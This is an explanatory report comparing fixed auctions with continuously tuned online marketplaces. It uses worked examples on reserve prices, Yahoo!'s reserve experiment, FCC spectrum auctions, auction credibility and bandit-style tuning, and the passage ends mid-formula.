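# Fixed Auctions and Continuously Tuned Marketplaces: Does Either Pursue a Goal, and Whose?

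## What are a fixed auction and a tuned marketplace?

An auction is a way of selling in which buyers make offers, called bids, and rules announced beforehand determine the winner and the price from those bids. In a fixed auction, someone chooses the rules and settings in advance and leaves them alone, whatever the results. In a tuned marketplace, now usually a website or an app, the operator keeps changing the settings based on measured results. A setting is any adjustable quantity in the rules, such as a minimum price, a fee, or how much customer ratings affect the order of search results. Economists have developed the theory of fixed auctions since the 1960s. Tuned marketplaces grew largely with online advertising, and they now also match drivers with riders and shoppers with goods. Whether either kind pursues a goal, and if so whose, is a question partly for economics and partly for the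 philosophy of action.

### A fire engine and a page of advertisements

Suppose a town council wants to sell an old fire engine but doesn't know what a collector would pay for it. A guessed price might be far too low, or too high for anyone to buy. So the council invites sealed bids and publishes a reserve price of $8,000, the lowest price at which it will sell. It uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three bids arrive, for $14,000, $11,500 and $6,000, so the engine sells for $11,500. If the second-highest bid had been $7,000, the winner would have paid the $8,000 reserve. If no bid had reached $8,000, the council would have kept the engine.

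The economist William Vickrey proved that this odd-looking format gives each bidder a reason to write down what the item is really worth to them. In *Design choices*, Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan count Vickrey's formats among those that online platforms have adapted most widely. The council, unaware of this, banks the money and keeps the same rules.

A search engine can sell the advertisements next to its search results by auction. A travel agent who wants to reach people searching for "Hawaii" bids an amount per click on that word. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz 2009) describes the simplest version of the sale, which economists call the generalized second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top position, the next-highest gets the one below, and so on. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, and pays the bid of the advertiser one place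 lower, or the reserve price if that is higher.

Suppose three advertisers bid 90, 60 and 25 cents, and the three positions draw 100, 70 and 49 clicks a day. Every Monday the operator checks the revenue and changes the reserve price.

| Week | Reserve | Top ad pays | Second ad pays | Third ad pays | Takings per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¢ | 60¢ | 25¢ | 10¢ | $82.40 |
| 2 | 20¢ | 60¢ | 25¢ | 20¢ | $87.30 |
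| 3 | 30¢ | 60¢ | 30¢ | (no ad) | $81.00 |

The first increase raises revenue. The second increase drives out the third advertiser, and the extra five cents a click from the second advertiser does not make up for the loss. So the operator goes back to 20 cents, or perhaps tries 24. Real platforms face the same trade-off. *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (2018) notes that a higher reserve may bring in more money, but one set too high excludes too many bids and leaves space unsold.

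The sums in the table are based on the generous assumption that advertisers never change their bids. Ostrovsky and Schwarz point out that bidders will bid differently if they know that today's bids will set tomorrow's reserve. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, call the reserve the auctioneer's main tool for raising revenue in repeated second-price auctions, and study how a seller can learn from past bids when bidders can see what the seller is doing.

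### The vocabulary of tuning

The search engine's Monday routine is a closed loop because the measured effects of one setting determine the next. The objective metric is the number the operator uses to judge a change. For the search engine it is takings per day; a social network might use the time people spend in the app. The tuner is whoever or whatever chooses the settings, which may be an analyst with a spreadsheet, a program or, most often, a combination of the two. The fire-engine sale has rules and a reserve but no closed loop, objective metric or tuner.

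Besides the reserve, a tuner can change how ads are ranked and what platform fee is charged. When Ostrovsky and Schwarz studied Yahoo!, it ranked ads largely by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which was higher for ads that users were likely to click. Under such a rule, a 50-cent bid with a score of 2 outranks a 90-cent bid with a score of 1, and a small change in how the company computes scores can reorder the page even if no advertiser changes a bid. The platform fee is the share of each sale that an operator keeps for bringing together other buyers and sellers. A ride-hailing company depends on this fee for its revenue, while the search engine in the example charges none because it sells its own space.

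Comparing this Monday's revenue with last Monday's is a poor way to judge a reserve price, because many other things change in a week. The usual solution is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users, advertisers or transactions to two versions of a system and compares the results. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (2016) describes a simple version for reserve prices, which divides all the auctions into a treatment group and a control group and applies the reserve only in the treatment group.

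### A scale with few cases at the ends

Most real marketplaces fall somewhere between the fire engine and the Monday routine, and Yahoo! moved along that scale within ten years. Its reserve price was 1 cent a click in 1998, and the company raised it to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003. Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe these changes as experimentation not guided by theory. This was a closed loop of a sort, but the changes came years apart, and an advertiser who signed up in 2004 would have seen a fixed price floor.

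In 2008 the company instead used several weeks of bids on 461,648 selected keywords to estimate, for each one, the reserve that would maximize revenue according to auction theory. It randomly assigned about 5 per cent of the keywords to keep the old 10-cent reserve and gave the rest a new reserve roughly midway between 10 cents and the estimate. It then compared 30 days before the change with 30 days after it.

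The measured effect of the new reserve prices depended heavily on the metric. Revenue per keyword rose almost 13 per cent relative to the control group, but leaving a single keyword out of the control group cut that figure to around 8 per cent. Search volumes were changing for reasons unrelated to reserves, including Mother's Day, the basketball playoffs and the Beijing Olympics. Ostrovsky and Schwarz therefore held each keyword's search volume constant and looked at revenue per search. The gain shrank to 2.7 per cent but became far more certain statistically. On keywords where theory recommended a reserve below 20 cents, the new prices reduced revenue by 9.2 per cent. Yahoo!, where Schwarz worked at the time, did not let them publish dollar amounts, so outsiders have only the percentages. As a next step, Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest finding the groups of keywords where the new reserves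 do badly and adjusting the reserves there.

Further along the scale, software does more of the adjusting. Li (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Price Design for Lazada Sponsored Search*, describes a system that computes reserve prices from billions of records at Lazada, an online shopping platform. The company tested the system with online A/B tests before putting it into full use. In display advertising, the trade in banner space on web pages, Carannante, Pagnozzi and Sartori report that sellers adjust reserves extensively. The largest exchanges run tens of billions of auctions a day, and Viljoen and colleagues observe that this volume lets an operator adjust the mechanism constantly.

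A marketplace's place on this scale depends on how far, and how regularly, its own results determine its settings, not on how often those settings change. If the council sold scrap metal every week and tied its reserve to the published price of steel, the reserve would change weekly but would not depend on how the council's own sales turned out, so this would still be a fixed auction. The price in a second-price auction depends on the bids, but that isn't tuning either, because the rule that sets the price stays the same. Tuning begins when results change the rule itself, so a council that lowers its reserve after two failed sales has taken a small step in that direction.

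### Four layers

People speak of "the market" as if it were one thing. In each of the cases above there are four things it might be.

| Layer | Fire-engine sale | Yahoo! search advertising, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three bidders | Advertisers, and the people searching |
| Rules and their settings | Sealed bids, second price, $8,000 reserve | Generalized second-price auction, quality scores, a reserve for each keyword |
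| Tuner | Nobody | The staff and software that estimated and tested reserves |
| Owner | The town council | Yahoo! Inc. |

The Yahoo! experiment shows why it matters to distinguish the participants, the rules and the tuner. After the change, the average results page carried an estimated 0.91 fewer advertisements. The tuner was seeking revenue, and the shorter page was a side effect. Saying that the market wanted fewer ads would be false of the advertisers who disappeared, because they had been bidding for those places until the new reserve priced them out. As a claim about the rules, it can only mean that these bids, under this reserve, produce a shorter list, which is arithmetic and involves no wanting.

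The owner's goal is harder to state, because a company usually cares about more than the number its tuner tracks. Yahoo!'s president told investors that the reserve-price project was probably the most significant product upgrade of the quarter, so revenue certainly mattered. But Yahoo! chose not to set each advertiser's reserve from the other advertisers' bids, although this would have removed the incentive to bid low now for a lower reserve later. It thought all advertisers on a keyword should face the same reserve, adjusted only for quality. Lazada included its wider concerns in the calculation. Li treats shoppers put off by unexpected advertisements as a hidden cost to the platform, and the reserve balances that cost against revenue.

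"The market wants X" can mean that traders prefer X, that the rules produce X, that a tuner is optimising for X, or that an owner is trying to achieve X. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### Why philosophers say that markets are not agents

The default position in philosophy is that a market has no goals of its own. Philip Pettit defines an agent broadly as a system that acts to bring about certain goals, whether fixed or flexible. An organised group can meet this definition, and Pettit (2023) counts states as agents but not the bond market, which he calls only a network of traders, each with their own goals. When a newspaper reports that the bond market wants smaller deficits, the phrase is shorthand for many people holding government debt, each worried about their own money, selling at about the same time.

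This account of the bond market is hard to fault, because nothing in the market apart from the traders, with their separate aims, could be aiming at anything. But the bond market as a whole has no operator who resets its rules every week and keeps whichever version scores best. Central banks do move bond prices, though mostly by buying and selling as very large participants. In terms of the four layers, the philosophers' standard example has participants and rules but no tuner and no single owner, so the argument that it has no goal does not cover marketplaces that have both.

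In mechanism design, the branch of economics that treats market rules as something to engineer, the designer picks a goal, such as efficiency or revenue, and works backwards to rules that should achieve it. In a fixed auction the designer does this once and leaves. Viljoen and colleagues argue that on a platform the designer stays, watches the participants and keeps revising the rules, until the result is a set of "market-like mechanisms" inside a single firm. They write as critics of the platforms, and their claim that this hardly counts as a market any more is much more open to dispute than their factual description. They also cite evidence from Scott Morton and Dinielli (2020) that buyers in most Google search auctions pay the reserve price. If that is right, the operator sets the price in those auctions, rather than a rival's bid.

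*Is the Invisible Hand an Agent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the doubt further from the perspective of someone used to running large computer systems. Even when nobody is in charge of such a system, control loops start new machines, balance the traffic and keep spending within a budget. The essay grants that markets do not think or deliberately follow explicit goals, but objects that people too often say "it's just the environment" and stop before asking what keeps the system stable. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that markets are agents, since many things are stable without being agents.

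### Whether there is a goal, and whose

Whether a system is goal-directed, meaning that the outcome it tends to bring about explains its behaviour, is a separate question from whose goal it is. The council had a goal, to get a decent sum for the fire engine, and the auction served that goal well. It does not follow that the auction was pursuing anything, since a tool can serve its user's goal without having one itself. In the search engine's case, people could agree that the marketplace is directed at higher revenue and still disagree about whether the goal belongs to the marketplace, the company, the people who picked the metric or, indirectly, the advertisers and users.

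The answer to the first question also depends on the system boundary, the line between what one counts as part of the system and what one counts as its environment. If the Monday routine stopped for a month with the reserve at 20 cents, the advertisers would go on bidding and the rules would go on ranking and charging, but the result would be a fixed auction like the council's. If revenue fell, no setting would change to restore it, because any steering towards revenue required the tuner. A marketplace defined as only the participants and the rules is therefore much like the sale of a fire engine, while one that includes the tuner responds to a fall in revenue by changing the reserve.

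## What does a fixed auction do once its rules are set?

Once a town council has published its reserve price and opened the sealed bids, it has almost nothing left to decide, because the rules determine the winner and the price. Fixed auctions are worth studying for how bidders behave when they know the rules won't change, and for how much a seller can gain by choosing a good reserve price in advance.

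### Why it pays to bid one's true value

Suppose a collector would pay up to $14,000 for the council's fire engine. He has to beat the highest rival bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. If he bids more than that amount, he wins and pays that amount, and if he bids less, he loses. His bid determines whether he buys the engine but doesn't affect the price. The table shows his results for three possible bids.

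| Amount to beat | He bids $10,000 | He bids $14,000 | He bids $16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | gains $5,000 | gains $5,000 | gains $5,000 |
| $12,000 | buys nothing | gains $2,000 | gains $2,000 |
| $15,000 | buys nothing | buys nothing | loses $1,000 |

The honest bid does at least as well as the other bids in every row, so he doesn't need to know which row he is in. Bidding low can only make him miss a purchase he would have been glad of, and bidding high can only add one he will regret. Vickrey published this argument in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Economists now call an auction strategy-proof if honest bidding is best whatever the other bidders do.

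In a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, a bidder who bids his full value makes no profit even if he wins. Everyone therefore bids below their value, by an amount that depends on the competition. If each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, starting at zero, Vickrey found that the equilibrium bid is half the bidder's value with two bidders and nine-tenths of it with ten. So a first-price bidder has to consider his rivals, while a second-price bidder only needs to know what the item is worth to him. Charging the third-highest bid, which Vickrey also considered, would not improve on the second-price rule, because people would then bid more than their values.

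The argument assumes that bidders do not collude and that each knows what the item is worth to him, whatever the others think. The second assumption fails for a dealer who would lower his estimate on learning that two experts had bid low, because their bids are evidence about the engine.

### The reserve that earns the most

The reserve only helps set the amount a bidder must beat, so a seller can raise it without giving anyone a reason to bid dishonestly. To see how high it should go, suppose the council also auctions unclaimed bicycles, one at a time, and scraps any that don't sell, so an unsold bicycle is worth nothing to it. Each sale draws two bidders. Let F(r) be the chance that a bidder's value is below the reserve r, and let f(r) be the density of values at r, which is roughly the chance that a bidder's value is within a dollar above r.

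Raising the reserve by a dollar changes the outcome in two cases:

- Exactly one bidder's value is above the new reserve. That bidder pays the reserve, so the council gains a dollar. The chance of this is 2 × F(r) × (1 − F(r)).
- The higher of the two values falls inside the one-dollar band. The council loses the sale, and with it r dollars. The chance of this is 2 × F(r) × f(r).

Revenue is highest where the expected gain equals the expected loss. The factor 2 × F(r) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

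r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r).

The common factor changes with the number of bidders but still cancels, so the best reserve does not depend on how many there are. If values are uniform between 0 and h, then F(r) = r/h and f(r) = 1/h, and the equation gives r = h/2.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved a much stronger result by comparing every selling procedure a seller could devise, not just different reserves. Any procedure can be replaced by an equivalent one in which bidders report their values and have no reason to lie, so he only had to search among those. If bidders look alike to the seller and have independent values, and the distribution of those values meets a mild condition, the best procedure for the seller is a second-price auction with the right reserve. Edelman and Schwarz, in *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment*, found that the same equation gives the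 best reserve for search advertising, where several positions are for sale at once.

The result depends on what the seller believes about the bidders. Suppose the seller believes that one bidder's value is uniformly distributed between $0 and $100 and another's between $0 and $60. Myerson's optimal auction gives each bidder a priority score, which is twice their value minus the top of their range. If the first bidder's value is $70 and the second's is $55, their scores are 40 and 50, so the second bidder wins. Subtracting more from the first bidder's score discourages that bidder from understating their value.

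### What happens when the bidders change

For two bidders with values uniform between 0 and h, expected revenue is the reserve times the chance that exactly one bidder is above it, plus the average lower value when both are above it, times the chance of that. Worked through, this comes to

revenue = h/3 + r²/h − 4r³/(3h²).

With values between $0 and $100 and a reserve of $50, there is a 50 per cent chance that only one bidder clears the reserve and pays $50, which adds $25.00 to expected revenue. There is a 25 per cent chance that both clear it. The lower value then averages $66.67, which adds $16.67, for a total of $41.67. The table shows expected revenue per bicycle at three reserves, first with values up to $100 and then after a cheap bicycle shop has opened in town and no bidder will pay more than $60.

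| Reserve | Values $0–100 | Bicycle unsold | Values $0–60 | Bicycle unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33.33 | 0% | $20.00 | 0% |
| $30 | $38.73 | 9% | $25.00 | 25% |
| $50 | $41.67 | 25% | $15.37 | 69% |

Before the shop opened, $50 was the best possible reserve. Now it is worse than no reserve at all, and the council scraps more than two bicycles in three. The reserve stays at $50 because a fixed auction has no tuner to change it when bicycles go unsold. The council will keep losing $9.63 a bicycle, compared with a $30 reserve, until someone looks at the accounts and sets a new reserve.

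Myerson pointed out that honest bidding remains the best policy in this kind of auction even if the seller has misjudged the spread of bidders' values. Someone who values a bicycle at $55 should still bid $55. The misjudgement costs the seller revenue, so Myerson attached the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning to his formula.

The reserve price matters less when there are more bidders. In Ostrovsky and Schwarz's calculation, the best reserve raises revenue by 25 per cent with two bidders and by less than a third of 1 per cent with six. Attracting one more bidder raises more revenue than setting the best reserve. With no reserve, three people who each value a bicycle at between $0 and $100 would bring in $50.00 on average. But small numbers of bidders are common even in very large sales. Maskin, in *Advances in Economics and Econometrics*, noted that US auctions of radio licences often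 drew only two or three serious bidders per licence.

Part of the seller's gain from a reserve comes at the bidders' expense. When Edelman and Schwarz simulated a search page with five advertisers, the best reserve raised the search engine's revenue by 68 per cent compared with no reserve, and cut the advertisers' surplus, the value they got beyond what they paid, by 59 per cent. In the bicycle sale, a $50 reserve also causes waste, because a quarter of the time the council scraps a bicycle that somebody wanted.

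### A price that rises with demand

Some fixed auctions respond to bidders during the sale. In an ascending clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price and asks who still wants to buy. The price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply, and then the sale ends.

Suppose three firms want one radio licence, which they value at $13 million, $9.5 million and $6.5 million. The price starts at $5 million and rises by $1 million a round. All three firms are still bidding at $6 million, two remain at $7 million, and only one remains at $10 million, so the auction ends. As Lucking-Reiley recounts, Vickrey showed that in a rising auction each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches her value and then leave. The winner pays about what the second-highest bidder was willing to pay, as in a sealed second-price auction.

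This is feedback, since demand in one round determines the price in the next. If the three firms' values fell by a third, the clock would stop at a lower price without anyone intervening. But the feedback changes only the price from round to round. The opening price, the size of each step, the number of licences and the stopping rule stay fixed, so if the opening price were $10 million, the licence would go unsold in every sale after the fall in values. The philosophers' tests later in this report address whether adjusting a price in this way amounts to pursuing a goal.

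A fixed auction can run without a computer. Vickrey described one used in the Dutch wholesale flower trade, in which a clock's motor-driven pointer started at a prohibitively high price and fell until a buyer pressed a button. The button stopped the pointer and lit a signal showing who had bought. Buyers faced the same problem as bidders in a first-price auction, because waiting lowered the price but made it more likely that someone else would buy the flowers.

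### Rules that change between sales

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio spectrum in the United States, runs clock auctions on a much larger scale. In June 2026, its Auction 113 sold seven bidders 200 licences for mobile network frequencies, for a net total of about $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Winning Bidders Announced for Auction 113* (2026). It used the "clock-1" format, in which every licence has its own clock and a supply of one. PolicyRisk's *FCC Auctions 200 Wireless Licenses*, a summary of the proposed rules, explains that prices rise on licences with excess demand and that bidding ends when no licence has more than one bidder left.

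Bidders knew all this more than five months before the first round. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) described the proposed format in March 2025, and the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) set the final procedures that December.

Between sales, though, the designers have a good deal of freedom. *Competitive bidding design options*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists formats they can choose from. One lets firms bid for quantities of interchangeable blocks, with a later stage to decide who gets which frequencies. Clock-1 has no such stage, because firms bid for particular licences from the start, as they had in the earlier Auction 108. The Auction 113 licences were left over from Auction 97 in 2014, in which two winning bidders selectively defaulted, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). The FCC took the licences back, consulted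 the industry, wrote new rules and offered them for sale again more than ten years later. Experience of one sale can shape the next, but only through officials, public comment and sometimes Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC's general power to hold auctions ran out on 9 March 2023, and a 2025 amendment restored it until 30 September 2034.

Congress also gave the designers several goals. In the section of the U.S. Code headed *Application for license*, it directed the FCC to promote the rapid spread of new technology, including to rural areas, and to encourage competition by avoiding an excessive concentration of licences and spreading them among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses. The FCC is also to recover part of the spectrum's value for the public and to see that the spectrum is used efficiently and intensively. The section attaches no weights to these goals, so a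 designer who could raise more money by selling everything to one firm would have to judge whether the extra money justified the loss of competition. But Congress barred the FCC from using expected revenue to justify its choice of which frequencies to auction.

None of these goals is part of the clock rule. The price rises while two firms want the same licence, whether they are giants or newcomers. Designers who want to help newcomers must do so separately, for example with a discount for small and rural bidders. In Auction 113, the gap between gross and net bids, which reflects such discounts, was $541,250, or about 0.015 per cent of the total.

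Congress still had a strong reason to care about how much this sale raised. Phillips Lytle reports that it had earmarked $3.3 billion of the proceeds for replacing untrusted foreign network equipment and $220 million for regional technology hubs. The sale raised only about $52 million more than those two sums combined. The R Street Institute's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again* objects to this focus on revenue, arguing that the main point of a spectrum auction is to move frequencies to the uses that consumers value most and that revenue is of "decidedly secondary importance". The clock would run the same way whichever view Congress took, because the disagreement is about what to sell, in what pieces and to whom, and people settle all of that before the first round.

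### What keeps the seller to the rules

So far the seller has obeyed the rules, but she may have good reason to break them. Suppose the council receives sealed bids of $90 and $60 for a bicycle in a second-price auction. The price should be $60, but an official could tell the winner that the second-highest bid was $89, and the winner would have no way to check. Vickrey saw this problem in 1961. He suggested showing the winner the second bid, and having a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids before the seller saw any, so that nobody could add a fake one at the last moment.

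*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives examples of such temptations. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out "chandelier" bids, which nobody has made, to make demand look higher than it is. In 2017, a trade newsletter reported that some sellers of online advertising were raising the price floor after the bids had come in.

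Akbarpour and Li ask which auctions give a seller no reason to do this. They imagine an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. She can depart from the rules only in safe ways, meaning that everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. Charging $89 on a bid of $90 is safe, because there might really have been a rival bid of $89. An auction is credible if following the rules earns the auctioneer at least as much, on average, as any safe departure.

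The first-price auction passes because the winner pays his own bid, so the seller cannot raise the price by lying about the other bids. The most she can get is the highest bid, which the rules already give her.

The ascending auction also passes, for a less obvious reason. Suppose a bicycle's price has reached $60 and one of the two bidders drops out. The auctioneer could pretend he is still there and push the price to $70. But she knows only that the remaining bidder's value lies between $60 and $100, so there is a one in four chance that he leaves before $70 and she sells nothing. Bluffing would bring in $52.50 on average, while following the rules brings in $60 for certain. Once the price has reached the optimal reserve of $50, bluffing never raises her expected revenue. If there had been no reserve and the first bidder had dropped out at $20, a bluff up to $50 would have worked five times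 in eight and brought in $31.25 on average, more than the $20 she would get under the rules.

| Format, with the optimal reserve | Each bidder acts only once | Honest bidding is best | Seller has no undetectable reason to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price sealed bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that no optimal auction can have all three properties, at least when only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent and similarly distributed. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows what the item costs her, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, although an ascending auction can still be both optimal and credible.

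The council may also be tempted to abandon the reserve. When both bidders value a bicycle below $50, the council is supposed to scrap the bicycle, even though one of them might have paid $45. If the council regularly offers such bicycles again the next week at a lower price, bidders will learn to wait, and the reserve will no longer bring in the higher price that justified it. To get the full $41.67, the council must be willing to lose a quarter of its sales.

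Sellers stick to their rules for a mixture of reasons. The law may require it, someone else may hold the bids, or the format may leave sellers nothing to gain by cheating. The FCC's statute is an example of the first reason. It requires the agency to allow time for public comment before it issues its bidding rules, and time afterwards for bidders to plan.

### Why today's bids must not set tomorrow's reserve

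The argument for honest bidding considered a single sale and assumed that the bidder could not affect the amount to beat. If the same people return next week, following this week's rules is no longer enough to support that argument.

Suppose a dealer values every bicycle at $80, his only rival always bids $20, and the reserve is $30. The council decides to set next week's reserve at half of this week's highest bid, reasoning that half the top value is the best reserve when values are uniformly distributed. If the dealer bids his true value, he pays $30 this week and gains $50. Next week's reserve is then $40, so he gains another $40, for a total of $90. If he bids $31, he still wins and pays $30 this week, but next week's reserve is $15.50. He then pays his rival's bid of $20 and gains $60, for a total of $110.

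Lying has earned the dealer $20 at the council's expense. It has also distorted the council's records, which now show a top bid of $31 from a man who would have paid $80. The low bid was risky, because a newcomer who valued the bicycle at $50 would have won it. To decide how low to bid, the dealer must guess who else might come, and the second-price auction was meant to spare him that guesswork.

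Vickrey considered a version of this problem outside auctions. He imagined a public agency that sets the price in a market with few traders and relies on those traders for information about supply and demand. The traders have an obvious reason to mislead it. Vickrey thought the agency might manage to resist in a stable market, but that this would be much harder if the right price kept changing, because the agency would have to keep adjusting its own price while persuading traders that nothing they did now would affect later adjustments.

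Whether a change in the reserve discourages honest bidding depends on what drives the change, not on its timing. A bidder still does best to bid honestly when the reserve follows an outside price, as the scrap-metal reserve follows the price of steel, because he can't influence that price. But if the council sets its reserve using past bids, as many online platforms do, he has a reason to hide what he would pay.

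## How does a platform tune its marketplace?

Many platforms still use past results to set the next price, because a fixed reserve can be badly wrong. Suppose a company takes over the sale of unclaimed bicycles for several hundred councils and auctions 600 a week. Each sale still draws two bidders, and an unsold bicycle still goes for scrap. The company inherits a $50 reserve, which was the best choice when bidders valued the bicycles at up to $100. Cheap bicycle shops have since opened everywhere, and nobody will now pay more than $60. The company can use its sale results to find a better reserve, even if it never learns about the shops.

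### One turn of the loop

The company first chooses its objective metric, here the average revenue per bicycle offered. If it averaged only over the bicycles that sold, a $59 reserve would look excellent even though few sold, because each of those would fetch at least $59.

Someone then proposes a new setting, say a $40 reserve. An A/B test compares it with the old one, with good bicycles and rainy days split about equally between the two groups. If the $40 group did better, the company launches the new reserve, which means applying it to every sale. Otherwise it discards the idea. Either way, the company then tests another change.

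| Test | Current reserve earns | Proposed reserve earns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 earns $15.37 | $40 earns $22.96 | Launch $40 |
| 2 | $40 earns $22.96 | $30 earns $25.00 | Launch $30 |
| 3 | $30 earns $25.00 | $20 earns $23.70 | Keep $30 |

These are long-run averages from the revenue formula for two bidders. A real test is noisier, since one bicycle may bring in nothing and the next $55. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, test 1 needs about 130 bicycles at each reserve, less than half a week's sales. Test 3 needs about 1,800 at each, or six weeks' sales, because revenue changes little near the best reserve. So the loop takes longer to correct a small mistake than a big one, and the bidders may have changed again before it finishes.

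Companies usually add guardrail metrics, which a change must not harm even if it improves the objective metric. For example, the councils might require that at least four in five bicycles find a buyer. The loop would then stop at about $26, giving up about 24 cents a bicycle to reduce scrap.

### Two field experiments on reserve prices

The proposals can come from a hunch or, as in Yahoo!'s 2008 experiment, from auction theory. Yahoo! first had to estimate what advertisers would pay. Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe how, for each keyword, it recorded the average number of bidders, the average bid and how widely the bids varied. It left out the highest bid because, above a certain level, the exact amount doesn't affect what anyone pays. It then simulated auctions with many different numbers of bidders and spreads of values, and kept the combination whose results were most like the real ones.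 It had to estimate the number of bidders too, because the old 10-cent reserve price had kept out anyone who valued a click at less than that.

The optimal-reserve formula turned these estimates into recommended reserves. The median recommendation was 20 cents, and for one keyword in ten it was 72 cents or more. For most keywords, Yahoo! moved the reserve 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way from the old 10 cents to the recommendation, so a keyword with a recommendation of 37 cents might get a reserve of 23.5 cents. In a simulated auction with six bidders, the old 10-cent reserve earned 86 per cent of the maximum revenue and 23.5 cents earned 96 per cent. Ostrovsky and Schwarz add that setting a reserve too high can lose much more revenue than setting it too low by the same amount. In the bicycle example, likewise, a reserve $10 above the best one loses $2.04 and a reserve $10 below it loses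 $1.30.

The revenue curve is so flat near the top that the experiment found no detectable difference between the 40, 50 and 60 per cent groups. It did find large differences between kinds of keyword, which were not visible in the overall gain of 2.7 per cent.

| Keywords | Estimated effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| Recommended reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
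| Recommended reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| 5.5 advertisers or more on average | about +2.5% |

The last two rows fit the theory's prediction that a reserve matters most when there are few bidders. The losses on cheap keywords probably arose because Yahoo! adjusted each advertiser's reserve for quality. When a keyword's reserve rose from 10 to 12 cents, the reserve for an advertiser with a popular ad could fall below 10 cents. For the rarely searched keywords, Ostrovsky and Schwarz speculate that advertisers don't bother to adjust their bids, or that the company had too little data to estimate values well. The losing keywords brought in little money, and the company planned to extend the new pricing to other countries.

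*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, published in *Marketing Science*, reports a later experiment in which researchers varied the reserve prices of a large publisher, a seller of advertising space on its own pages, to see how advertisers responded. Reserves raised revenue by 35 per cent compared with a zero reserve.

The size of a reported gain depends on what the control group was paying, so the publisher's reserves did not necessarily work 13 times as well as Yahoo!'s. Yahoo! was comparing its new prices with an existing 10-cent reserve. In the original bicycle sale, with values up to $100, a $50 reserve earns 25 per cent more than no reserve but only about 8 per cent more than a $30 reserve.

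The publisher's data also suggested that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions, or showings of an ad, for a campaign to reach enough people, which the bicycle model leaves out. An advertiser with that need can't simply stop buying when the price goes up. The researchers included this need in a model of demand and used it to choose reserves, which raised revenue by nine percentage points more than a solution that ignored the need. They then ran another field experiment, in which revenue tended to be highest close to the reserves chosen with the model. The publisher therefore went through the loop twice, using the results of one experiment to propose reserves for the next.

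### Handing the choice to an algorithm

An A/B test wastes money while it runs, because half the bicycles get the worse reserve until the end. Bandit methods reduce that waste by shifting sales towards whichever reserve has earned most so far. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because the problem is like that of a gambler choosing among several machines without knowing which pays best.

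Such an algorithm has four parts. The state is what it knows about the situation before it chooses, such as the season or the number of bidders. The action is its choice, here a reserve of $30, $40 or $50. The reward is the result, here the average revenue per bicycle that week. The update rule changes the algorithm's estimates in the light of the reward. A simple rule for the bicycles would be

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate).

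Suppose there is only one state, and each week the algorithm uses the reserve with the highest estimate. Its estimates are accurate for the time before the shops opened. The table shows what it does afterwards, again using long-run averages for the rewards.

| Week | Estimate for $30 | Estimate for $40 | Estimate for $50 | Reserve used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38.73 | $40.80 | $41.67 | $50 | $15.37 |
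| 2 | $38.73 | $40.80 | $28.52 | $40 | $22.96 |
| 3 | $38.73 | $31.88 | $28.52 | $30 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $31.87 | $31.88 | $28.52 | $40 | $22.96 |
| 5 | $31.87 | $27.42 | $28.52 | $30 | $25.00 |
| 6 | $28.43 | $27.42 | $28.52 | $50 | $15.37 |
| 7 | $28.43 | $27.42 | $21.94 | $30 | $25.00 |

The algorithm abandons $50 after one bad week but goes back to it in week 6, because by then its estimates for the other reserves have fallen too. It tries $40 twice more, in weeks 8 and 13, and from week 14 it stays at $30.

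Staying at $30 is a problem if the shops close and values return to their old range. Revenue at $30 would rise to $38.73, so nothing would prompt the algorithm to try another reserve, and the company would miss the $41.67 it could earn at $50. The standard remedy is to explore, for instance by giving one bicycle in twenty a randomly chosen reserve. Exploring costs a little revenue every week, but it lets the algorithm detect when conditions have changed.

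Reinforcement learning deals with a further complication, which is that today's action may change tomorrow's state. Go back to the time when values ran up to $100, and suppose that bidders who keep going home empty-handed eventually stop coming. At a $50 reserve, let each sale carry a one in ten chance that one of the two bidders gives up for good. At $30, let the chance be one in fifty. A bandit algorithm looks only at the revenue from the current sale and prefers $50, which earns $41.67 against $38.73. A reinforcement-learning algorithm also counts what the action does to later sales. It moves each estimate towards

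revenue now + 0.9 × the best estimate in the state that follows,

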